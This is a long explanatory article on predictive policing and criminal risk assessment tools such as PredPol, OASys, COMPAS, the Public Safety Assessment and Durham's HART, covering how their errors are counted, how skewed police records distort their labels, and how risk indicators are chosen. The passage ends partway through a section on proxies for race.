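# Predictive policing and criminal risk assessment: how indicators are chosen and who is misclassified

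## What the tools are and how their mistakes are counted

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts to decide where police officers go and whom they watch. Criminal risk assessment applies much the same methods to people who have been arrested or convicted, to help courts, prisons and probation services decide what to do with them. In both cases, software uses patterns in past records to score a place or a person, and an official decides whether to act on the score. Supporters think this works better than an officer's hunch, while critics think it feeds old enforcement habits back to the police as if they were neutral facts. Whichever view is right, much depends on how often the forecasts are wrong and about whom.

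### Three families of tool

A place-based tool forecasts where and when crime will enter police records, usually for small cells on a map. In *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a National Academies workshop summary, the law professor Andrew Ferguson describes an early tool whose designers borrowed from seismology. They treated some property crimes as having aftershocks, because one burglary raises the chance of a similar one nearby soon afterwards. The software used the type, time and place of past incidents and calls to the police to map the areas at higher risk. PredPol, a well-known commercial product, worked on this idea. The forecasts help police decide where to patrol during a shift.

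The other two families are both person-based tools, meaning they score named individuals, but they differ in who uses the score and when. Police forces use the scores to make lists. Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, has an Offender Management App designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, quote a senior officer who spoke of a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals, apparently meaning this app. Some people in the app have no score. The force told John Pegram, a local campaigner, that he had a profile but no risk score, because it had not linked him to any offence in the past two years.

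Police forces use such lists in very different ways. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police described several at the National Academies workshop. Under "focused deterrence", police and other agencies offer people on the list a choice between social services and closer attention from the police. Other forces skip the offer and go straight to home visits, surveillance and more arrests. Some use a threat score to warn officers before they meet someone, which Mourtgos thought could make the meeting go worse. Lists can also include likely victims. Chicago's Strategic Subject List tried to identify people likely to shoot someone or to be shot.

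The third family is risk assessments for bail, sentencing, prison and probation. The main one in England and Wales is the Offender Assessment System, OASys. A prison or probation officer fills in sections on topics such as housing, work, drugs and attitudes. One formula in OASys also uses the person's sex, age, type of offence and number of previous sanctions, and gives a percentage chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*, obtained figures showing 9,420 completed assessments in one week of January 2025. The scores inform decisions on bail, sentence, type of prison and access to rehabilitation programmes. The Ministry of Justice plans to replace OASys during 2026. American equivalents include COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which judges consult when deciding on pretrial release. Warren,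 Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, note that such tools are nominally advisory but often shape the judgement.

Sources disagree about whether these tools are artificial intelligence. Statewatch describes OASys as using machine learning, whereas McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, call it a structured actuarial system and contrast it with AI. Warren and colleagues would count as AI any tool that infers the likelihood of future events from historical data. The choice of definition greatly affects how many tools one finds, but not how one counts their errors.

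### From parole tables to commercial software

Forecasting of this kind is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and scored each on 21 factors, so that a parole board could look up how often men with similar totals had failed on parole. The Parole Board in England and Wales began using a reconviction score in 1976, according to Police Professional's *Behind the numbers*, and OASys followed between 2001 and 2005. Police began using statistics later. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, who was a police officer 40 years ago, told the National Academies workshop that sergeants then sent extra officers wherever looked crime-prone. In 1989 Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that about 3% of addresses in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. Findings like that led to hot spots policing, which sends extra patrols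 to places with much recent recorded crime, chosen by simple counts or density maps.

Hot spots policing already assumes that crime next month will be concentrated where it was last month. Place-based software replaces a simple count of past crimes with a model, so it should be compared with that count, and beating random patrol proves little. Vendors sold such software widely in the 2010s. Around 2016 the US research group Upturn found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police forces had used a predictive system and at least 11 more were exploring one. Los Angeles and Chicago later dropped their person-based programmes after critical reviews by inspectors general, and Kent Police, the first UK force to try predictive policing software, cancelled its PredPol contract.

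The term "predictive policing" lost popularity faster than the practice did. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the full proceedings of the same workshop, Ferguson observes that "data-driven policing" remains popular. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected forecasts to arrive as one feature of larger software packages, whether or not a force had set out to buy them, which makes the tools hard to count.

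### How many are in use

The widest UK count comes from Amnesty International UK, which campaigns for a ban on predictive policing tools. Its 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used them. Thirty-two had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones, so at least ten had used both. These figures count any force that has ever used a tool, so the number using one today could be much lower.

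A newer count covers tools instead of forces. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) announced a map of 70 AI tools across criminal justice in England and Wales, the work of a research project called Probable Futures. Of these, 27 were live and around 34 were at trial or pilot stage. People sometimes read the 70 as a count of crime-prediction systems, which it isn't: it takes in transcription, redaction and facial recognition. Statewatch's *England and Wales* gives the useful breakdown. Only 19 of the 70 combine inputs "to enrich or predict", and some of those forecast things other than crime, such as whether an investigation into a minor assault is likely to succeed. One that does belong here is Corvus IOM Case, which gives West Yorkshire Police a score for a person's likelihood of reoffending. (Statewatch puts the number of trialled tools at 27, with more than a dozen others experimental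 or of unknown status. The gap from the university's 34 probably comes down to how each sorted the experimental ones.)

The map contains at most 19 forecasting tools, but it is incomplete. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) is based on public sources and, at that stage, 16 interviews, including some with officers from seven forces. Some people the researchers approached refused or withdrew. The map also includes only tools that use machine learning, which would exclude OASys if the description of it as actuarial is correct.

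The United States has no comparable national figure, and Warren and colleagues describe the data on adoption as limited. The closest is the Justice AI Tracker from Georgetown University's Evidence for Justice Lab, whose first release covers the 100 largest cities, according to StateScoop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Atlas of Surveillance*, last updated in August 2026, records police technologies, including predictive policing, in more than 6,000 jurisdictions, and its compilers think they have found only a small part of what is in use. In CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*, a spring 2024 survey of Michigan local governments, 2% said their police already used such tools, 17% thought adoption likely and 51% did not know.

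### What goes into the records

All these tools learn from police records, which include only some of the crime that happens. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of the UK's systems, distinguishes two main ways the police learn of an offence. A victim or witness may tell them (a reported incident), or officers may find it through their own proactive work (a discovered incident). Recorded crime consists of both. Most recorded burglaries are reported by householders. Most recorded drug possession is discovered by officers, since nobody involved has a reason to call the police, so the number of discovered incidents depends partly on where officers happen to be.

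Developers cannot observe all offending, so they train a tool on an outcome label, a recorded event that stands in for offending, such as a rearrest within two years. A group's base rate is the share of its members to whom that label applies. Most tools produce a score, and someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the agency treats a person or place as high risk.

### Counting the mistakes

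Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will offend in the next two years, a base rate of 10%. "Offend" here means "be recorded as having offended", so someone who offends and is never caught counts as a non-offender. A tool flags 150 of the 1,000 as high risk, and 60 of those 150 go on to offend.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
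| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to offend (60 out of 150, or 40%). Recall is the share of eventual offenders whom the tool flagged (60 out of 100, or 60%), and the false negative rate is the share of them it missed (40 out of 100, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of people who do not go on to offend but were flagged (90 out of 900, or 10%).

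The 90 wrongly flagged people can be counted as a share of two different totals, which causes confusion. They are 10% of everyone who will not offend and 60% of everyone on the list. A vendor could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be describing the same tool correctly. A person who has no intention of offending and wonders about the chance of being flagged needs the false positive rate, which is 10%. An officer holding the list, or a judge looking at one high score, needs the precision, which is the share of flagged people who will offend, here 40%.

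Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the tool sorts correctly, is the least helpful measure here because the outcome is uncommon. This tool sorts 870 people correctly, or 87%, while a tool that flagged nobody would sort 900 correctly.

None of these numbers is fixed, because the agency can move the threshold. Suppose the same tool, with the same scores, runs at a stricter and a looser setting as well:

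| Threshold | Flagged | Of whom offend | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| Middle | 150 | 60 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Loose | 300 | 80 | 27% | 80% | 24% |

Going from the strict setting to the loose one catches 50 more people who will offend and wrongly flags 200 more who will not. Only a score that ranks people more correctly can reduce both errors at once. With a given score, the choice of threshold is a judgement about which mistake is worse. In a bail decision, the two mistakes are locking up somebody who would have come back to court without trouble and releasing somebody who then commits a crime. Often nobody makes this judgement explicitly. For example, a police force with only enough staff to watch 50 people in effect uses the strict setting, however it weighs the two mistakes.

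Researchers often sum up a tool with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who will offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The tool in the table has an AUC of roughly 0.82 whether the agency flags 50 people or 300.

The same arithmetic works for places, with map cells in the rows instead of people. It also works on real audits if they report enough figures. Wilding and Burgess report data from July 2025 for the model behind Avon and Somerset's app. It identified one in three of the people who went on to offend, a recall of about 33%, and one in four of those it flagged did not offend, a precision of about 75%. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the base rate, which is the share of people with scores who offended. If one in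 ten offended, the model would have wrongly flagged about 1.2% of those who did not offend; if three in ten offended, about 4.8%.

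## What the tools are trained to predict: arrests and crime records in place of crime

The error rates described so far all compare a forecast with a record, because no database lists every crime committed. The records miss offenders whom the police never catch, and if the police arrest an innocent person whom the tool flagged, the forecast counts as correct. These errors matter more because the share of crime missing from the records varies by offence, place and group.

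### From offence to conviction

Many crimes, including burglaries, are never reported to the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the annual report on a large US household survey, estimates that police learned of about 30% of property crimes and 48% of violent ones. For violent crimes, the figure was 22% when the victim was aged 12 to 17 and 58% when the victim was 65 or older. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reviews research showing that a report is more likely if the victim is a woman, somebody else was present or the offender had a weapon, and that distrust of the police makes a report less likely. In Milwaukee, after the public learned of police violence against an unarmed Black man, residents of Black neighbourhoods were far less likely to report crimes.

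Next, an officer decides whether to record a crime, and which one. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites an example from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones, while racially mixed communities complained less to begin with. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York police commanders said that pressure from above to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing a complaint.

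Most burglaries never lead to an arrest because the police don't find a suspect. An arrest may follow from a fingerprint, a witness, or a street search that turns up stolen goods, so people whom officers search often are more likely to be caught. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring a charge, and a court decides whether to convict. Both decisions depend on the evidence, but also on the willingness of witnesses to appear and the quality of the defence lawyer. Who is arrested for drug possession depends almost entirely on whom officers search.

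Modest differences in reporting, recording and arrest rates can compound. Suppose two areas of equal population, North and South, each have 1,000 burglaries. In North, residents report 50% of them, police record 90% of the reports, and 10% of the recorded burglaries lead to an arrest, which gives 450 records and 45 arrests. In South the rates are 40%, 80% and 8%, which gives 320 records and about 26 arrests. A place-based tool trained on recorded burglaries would rate the burglary risk in North about 40% higher than in South. In the training data for a person-based tool that predicts arrests, people in North would be arrested for burglary about 75% more often. The differences can also cancel out. If police in South made arrests for 14% of recorded burglaries, both areas would have about 45 arrests. Evidence of bias at one step is therefore not enough to tell whether the final label is skewed,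 or in which direction.

### Rearrest, reconviction or return to custody

Anyone building a person-based tool has to choose which event, such as an arrest or a conviction, to use as the outcome label. American tools often use rearrest. In England and Wales, OASys predicts proven reoffending, meaning an offence that ends in a conviction or a formal caution.

Rearrests come quickly and in large numbers, which makes it easier to fit a model, but they include people who did nothing wrong. Using reconvictions instead removes many of those mistakes, but it also leaves out guilty people whose cases collapsed, and a short follow-up period misses late convictions because courts are slow. It does little to correct for uneven policing, since courts can convict only people the police have caught. Some convictions are also wrong. Richardson and colleagues cite a federal investigation in Chicago, which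 found that officers' inaccurate reports had sometimes led to false arrests and convictions.

The label "return to custody" can include people who committed no new crime, such as someone on probation who goes back to jail for missing a meeting. This outcome also depends on whether a person is under supervision and how strictly the supervising officer applies the rules.

The choice of outcome can change what the data show about race. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, studied 8,690 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. They followed each defendant from first release from custody until a rearrest, a return to custody without a new offence, or the end of the data in April 2016. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, the cumulative share rearrested was up to 6.5 percentage points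 higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The medium-risk and high-risk groups showed no detectable racial gap in rearrest, and no risk group showed one in returns to custody without a new offence.

The gap in the low-risk group seems solid. It remained when Han and colleagues compared only people with identical scores, and when they randomly moved 10% of Black defendants from the low-risk to the medium-risk group and 10% of white defendants from medium to low, which should have shrunk it. But the label also depends on the length of the follow-up. The gap became statistically detectable only about nine months after release, so a study with a six-month follow-up would probably have reported no difference.

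Han and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because Black defendants had less access to stable housing, jobs and support after release. They also mention that the police may have watched Black defendants more closely. If worse circumstances led to more offending, COMPAS underestimated the risk that low-scoring Black defendants would offend. If closer policing led to more arrests for the same behaviour, the score may have been right about offending and the arrest label misleading. The equal rates of return to custody don't show which explanation is right, because probation officers and courts decide who returns to custody, while police make the arrests.

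A tool trained on arrests can misjudge how often different groups offend, and testing it against arrest records cannot reveal the error. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 in each group commit an offence. Police arrest 30% of the offenders in the first group and 45% in the second, making 60 arrests in the first and 90 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests will rate the second group's average risk as 50% higher, and a check against arrest records will show that it is perfectly calibrated. To find the mistake, researchers need information about offending that didn't come from the police.

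### When victims' reports are the label

Vendors of place-based tools have a good answer to part of this problem. PredPol's makers say their software uses only the type, place and time of crimes, and leaves out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations. HunchLab's makers, also American, said they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. If the worst bias comes from what officers go looking for, such tools should avoid most of it.

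Akpinar and colleagues tested whether victims' reports alone could skew a forecast. They needed to know how much crime each district had and how much of it victims reported. Few cities publish both, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce does, based on a survey of about 10,000 residents. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18% across 19 districts, and the share of victims who reported it ranged from 13% to 33%.

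The researchers used these figures to simulate six years of crime. They generated crimes with the same kind of aftershock model that PredPol uses, matched the totals to each district's victimisation rate, and then deleted crimes at random until only the reported share remained. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Every day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, nearly 6% of the city. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

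The model with complete data picked about the right number of squares in every district. The model with reported crimes picked on average only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims went to the police, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be picked. A much simpler model, a weighted average of each square's past crimes, gave similar results, so a force that used plain counts instead of PredPol would have had the same problem.

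Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate only partly corrects for under-reporting. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates, which no police force would know. The number of hot spots per district came closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong squares. When only 13 crimes in 100 reach the data, which squares they come from depends largely on luck, and dividing every forecast in the district by the same rate magnifies these chance differences. A follow-up paper, *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024), examined under-reporting in the data a tool uses as indicators. This also typically widened the gaps between groups, and new correction methods had only some success.

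The simulation favored the forecasting model because the model had the same form as the process that produced the crimes. It included no patrols, and so no feedback loop, which means the skew came from reporting alone. Reporting rates vary widely across Bogotá, and the skew would be smaller in a city where victims report more evenly. The simulation also applied each district's reporting rate to crimes committed there, although the survey records where victims live. The skew did not simply hurt the poor. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the areas with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones.

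### Crimes that police misrecord

Victims' reports still pass through an officer, who may record something different. Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, examines the consequences in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018). His connection to PredPol gave him a stake in the answer, though he starts by assuming that police bias is real.

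Brantingham assumes that a biased officer acts against the interests of whichever member of the disfavoured group is present. If that person is a victim, the officer records the crime as less serious than it was, perhaps listing a burglary as vandalism. If the person is a suspect, the officer records it as more serious, and a trespass becomes a burglary. Police mostly hear of burglaries and assaults from victims, so he expects downgrading to be much more common than upgrading. A tool that forecasts burglary would then send too few patrols to the group's neighbourhoods. Drug offences, which officers mostly discover by dealing with suspects, would have the opposite effect.

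Brantingham then simulated a single location with 620 crimes and removed 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of them at random, as if officers had downgraded them. Each time, he refitted the aftershock model. The estimated background rate of crime fell steadily, but the change stayed within the normal variation between unbiased simulations until about 20% of the crimes were removed. Adding false crimes, as if officers had upgraded incidents, had an effect at lower percentages. He saw cause for concern once upgraded crimes exceeded 5% of the total. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) interpreted his results as showing a noticeable effect at 10%, the next level he tried.

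These thresholds are less reassuring than they look. Random variation pushes some locations up and others down, but bias against one group pushes all of its neighbourhoods in the same direction, so an effect too small to notice in one square can still move many patrols across a city. Brantingham acknowledges that removing crimes at random isn't realistic, and that bias affecting clusters of crimes might give quite different results. He adds that a small change can drop a square near the cut-off from the list, while a square with very high crime will stay on regardless. The reporting gaps in Bogotá were also far above 20%. If victims in Usaquén had reported crimes as often as those in Kennedy, the police would have heard of 28 in every 100 instead of 13, so more than half of those records were missing.

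Officers broke the law in producing some police records, which is a worse problem than skewed data. Richardson and colleagues identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive tools around the time official investigations or court-monitored settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the tools. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

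Richardson and colleagues' strongest case is Chicago. The city's Strategic Subject List scored people mainly on arrest records, in years when federal investigators found a pattern of unconstitutional police conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The list scored 56% of the city's Black men under 30. Richardson and colleagues think it extremely likely that tainted data also reached the tool in New Orleans, but secrecy about the system prevented them from checking. Their study shows that tainted data were available to the tools, and that the Chicago tool almost certainly used them. It doesn't measure how much those data changed any forecast. That would require refitting a tool without the tainted records, and few outsiders have had the access to try.

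### How well records capture serious crime

A narrower defence of the tools is that victims do report most serious crimes, so forecasts of those crimes rest on fairly good data. The American victim survey supports this for some offences. Tapp and Coen give these shares of crimes that came to police attention:

| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
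| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |

Victims often reported car theft in both years, probably because insurers usually want a police report. Race makes less difference to reporting than many critics would expect. The police heard of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims and 48% of those against white victims in 2024, and 56% and 42% in 2023. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, against 25% to 33% for other pairings. They also cite research in which people in poor neighbourhoods were less likely to report simple assaults, but not robberies or aggravated assaults. On this evidence, racial differences in victims' reporting probably don't badly distort a map of recorded robberies in an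 American city.

The survey's estimates of how often victims report crimes to police are weaker evidence than they first appear. The share of robberies reported rose from 42% to 73% in a single year, while the share of sexual assaults reported fell from 46% to 24%. Victims are unlikely to have changed their habits that fast. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half answered a redesigned questionnaire, and serious crimes are rare enough that a few interviews can change the result. The old questionnaire also produced a much lower estimate of property crime in 2024, at 97.6 per 1,000 households. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 138.0 for the same year, using the new questionnaire. Vandalism, which the new total includes, accounts for only about 10 of the difference. If the old survey missed that much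 crime, its estimates of the share reported to police may also be wrong.

Police records and the survey also differ on how much violent crime has fallen. Truman and Tapp report that the rate of violent crime other than simple assault fell 25% between 2024 and 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that violent crime in police records fell 9.3% over the same period. The two series cover somewhat different offences and the survey has a wide margin of error, so some difference is normal. Both show a decline, but a patrol map depends on differences between streets, and neither series goes down to that level.

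Police may record a crime incorrectly even when the victim reports it promptly. Richardson and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, after the force had begun working with PredPol. It is unknown whether the software ever used those records.

Victim surveys can't measure drug offences, so researchers ask people about their own behaviour. In the US government's annual survey of drug use, Black and white Americans report using illegal drugs at broadly similar rates, yet Black Americans have long made up a much larger share of drug arrests than of the population. People may not answer truthfully, and many arrests are for selling rather than use. Even so, a tool trained to predict drug arrests will mostly forecast where and whom the police search, so PredPol's decision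 to leave out drug offences was sensible.

The defence is weaker for person-based tools, even for serious crimes. From a victim's call, the police learn that a robbery happened on a certain street at a certain time, which is enough for a place-based tool, but they seldom learn the robber's name. To label a person as a robber, they have to solve the case, and they leave many robberies unsolved. Victims' descriptions offer a partial check on whom the police arrest. Tapp and Coen report that victims in 2024 described the offender as Black in 28% of violent incidents where they gave a race, while Black people made up 12% of the population. Some of the racial gap in arrests for violence therefore probably exists before the police act. But a person-based tool has to learn from data on individuals, and descriptions of a group cannot show whether the police arrested the right person or how many others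 they never caught.

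## How indicators of individual risk are chosen

After choosing an outcome label, the developer of a person-based tool decides which facts about a person go into the forecast. Experts can draw up a list from theories about why people offend. Statisticians can test many possible indicators against past cases and keep the few that predict best. Developers can also feed most of what an agency has on file into a machine-learning program to find patterns. Many tools combine these methods.

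### Questionnaires built on theory

COMPAS has more than a hundred questions, which staff answer from records and an interview. According to the think tank R Street Institute (2023), the broad topics are criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. The company behind COMPAS treats the specifics as commercially confidential, so a defendant cannot work out which answers raised the score, or by how much.

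Dutch probation officers fill in a similar questionnaire called RISC. It covers past offending, housing, daily activities, money, close relationships, social network, substance use, psychological functioning and attitude. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), RISC's designers picked each topic because research had linked it to reoffending.

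Testing whether each indicator predicts reoffending by itself doesn't show whether it adds information to the others. Debt, unemployment and drug use tend to go together, so each can predict reoffending, but once an officer knows two of them, the third adds almost nothing. Two officers may also rate the same man's attitude differently in an interview. But an interview can reveal things that no database holds, such as a recent split from a partner.

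Agencies can also write expert judgement directly into software, without a questionnaire. The US Border Patrol uses cameras that read number plates and an algorithm that flags unusual journeys for an agent to inspect. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) found that the agency wrote its own criteria for suspicion, which include using back roads, driving a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not establish how the algorithm defines a short trip. A former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to develop in the field.

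Once the system has flagged a car, agents may ask local police to stop it for a minor traffic offence. Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and went to a business meeting. Deputies near San Antonio then held him at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove parcels between immigrant communities in South Carolina and Mexico, for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. They found no contraband but arrested him for carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him.

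It is unclear how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no seizures based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott found nothing in his car and said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The agency says it does not discuss operational details, citing national security. Without a count of the innocent drivers who were flagged, outsiders cannot tell which criteria are useful. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the programme has run under administrations of both parties.

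### A checklist fitted to past cases

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) relies much more on data. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers tested hundreds of possible risk factors and kept the nine that best predicted missed court dates and new crime before trial. Once a model includes a few facts about someone's record, most further facts add little new information, so using only nine factors is not very restrictive.

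Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a public guide for courts, lists how many points each answer adds towards three outcomes: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. For example, an invented defendant, Daniel, is 21 and under arrest for stealing a bicycle. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence) and one missed court date, from last year. He has never served a sentence in jail or prison.

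| Factor | Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
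| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score out of 6 | | 4 | 5 | 2 (no flag) |

(For missed hearings and violent arrests, a person gets one point for having any conviction, so a felony on top of the misdemeanour would add nothing.)

Daniel scores 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest. Three of his seven points come from a pending charge. If the prosecutor dropped that charge, his score would fall to 3. If the charge remained but he were 23, his score would be 4. A 40-year-old with a misdemeanour, a felony, a violent conviction and a past prison sentence, but no pending charge or missed hearings, would also score 4, one less than Daniel. If police had arrested Daniel for assault instead of theft, that accusation would have brought his violence points to four, enough for a flag.

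Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from combining the three scores. This makes sense because someone who forgets hearings is not necessarily dangerous. It also forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand because they might make mistakes.

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) could test only what the records contained. The PSA does not count unemployment or homelessness, according to San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021), and Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) specifies that only a defendant's adult criminal history counts. The score also does not reflect why a defendant missed a hearing, such as whether they ran away or had no bus fare.

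### Machine learning on an agency's own files

Durham Constabulary, in the north-east of England, built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the University of Cambridge. HART was a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees from random samples of past cases. At each branch, the program picks the indicator that best separates people with different outcomes. Its forecast for a new case is the outcome that the most trees predict. Most of HART's 34 indicators were about past offending, and the others included age, sex and postcode.

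In a random forest, nobody sets the points. The program can use combinations that a checklist would miss, for example giving a recent arrest more weight for a teenager than for a man of 50, but nobody can write the result out as a table like Daniel's. The developers still decide which files go in and which mistakes matter more. The police used HART's forecasts to choose people for Checkpoint, a programme that offered four months of support in place of prosecution. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* describes the offer as going to people whom HART rated as medium risk, meaning likely to reoffend but not with serious violence. A person's postcode could therefore affect whether they got a chance to avoid a charge.

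Bristol used a wider range of files. From 2016 the city council and Avon and Somerset Police combined records on nearly half a million residents in one database, including data on housing, mental health and school meals as well as police intelligence. A police data scientist then built a model to identify children at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been sexually abused, and the model gave high scores to children who resembled them. Wilding and Burgess report that persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and an official "in need" label all raised a child's score, and that the model also used links to other people considered vulnerable or dangerous. A second model, for criminal exploitation, used data on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. The force modelled adult offending separately.

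A model built this way finds children who resemble victims the authorities already know about. Gary Davies, who led the team, said most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers. One council worker complained that girls exploited by gangs did not come up because they didn't fit the pattern.

The models got worse when the police rebuilt them using only police data. The police had wanted to cover all five council areas in the region but could not agree on data sharing with the other councils. Council staff then found that vulnerable children were missing from the lists, and one noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models. Social Finance, a non-profit organisation that reviewed the project, wanted to test them but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Without a record of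 how the models worked, it is hard to see how anyone could settle what effect they had. Davies says that his staff never relied on the scores, while Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol, thinks they seriously affected some young people.

### Indicators a person can change

Age and past convictions are static indicators, which stay the same or change in only one direction. Employment, relationships and drug use are dynamic indicators, which can improve or worsen. The reoffending formula in OASys uses only static indicators, so a man who stops drinking and finds a job keeps the same score. Static indicators are easy to collect and hard to dispute, because a clerk can copy them from a database.

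Dynamic indicators can add accuracy. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* notes that an English score for serious non-sexual violence performs better with them than without. They also give probation officers something to work on. The Dutch probation service uses both static and dynamic indicators for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R asks ten questions, such as whether the man has ever lived with a partner for two years and whether any victim was a stranger. STABLE-2007 covers thirteen matters, including loneliness, impulsiveness and hostility towards women. STATIC-99R sets the risk category, and a low or high result on STABLE-2007 moves it down or up one level. Two men with identical pasts can therefore end up two levels apart.

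Answering such questions consistently takes a lot of training. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that Dutch officers train for about six months, and that the manuals for these tools and a third one run to more than 560 pages. Yet the probation service's software does not calculate the combined category. The service also had no evidence that STABLE-2007 predicts reoffending among Dutch men.

The PSA falls in between. All its indicators concern age, charges or the past, but a few count for less over time. A missed hearing adds two points to the score for missing court if it happened within the past two years, and one point if it is older. A conviction from 20 years ago counts as much as one from last month.

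Calling an indicator "changeable" doesn't mean that the person is able to change it. A criminal record, for example, can make it hard to find work. A changeable indicator may also predict reoffending without causing it. If steady people both keep jobs and stay out of trouble, finding a job for an unsteady person will lower their score but may not lower their actual risk as much.

### Why deleting race leaves its effects in place

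Most developers leave race out of their indicators, but this reduces its influence less than one might expect because other indicators act as proxies for it.

Suppose a tool covers 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. Over two years, police rearrest 30% of group A and 20% of group B. Four in five members of group A live in East, and four in five of group B live in West. Within each group, people in East and West are equally likely to be rearrested.

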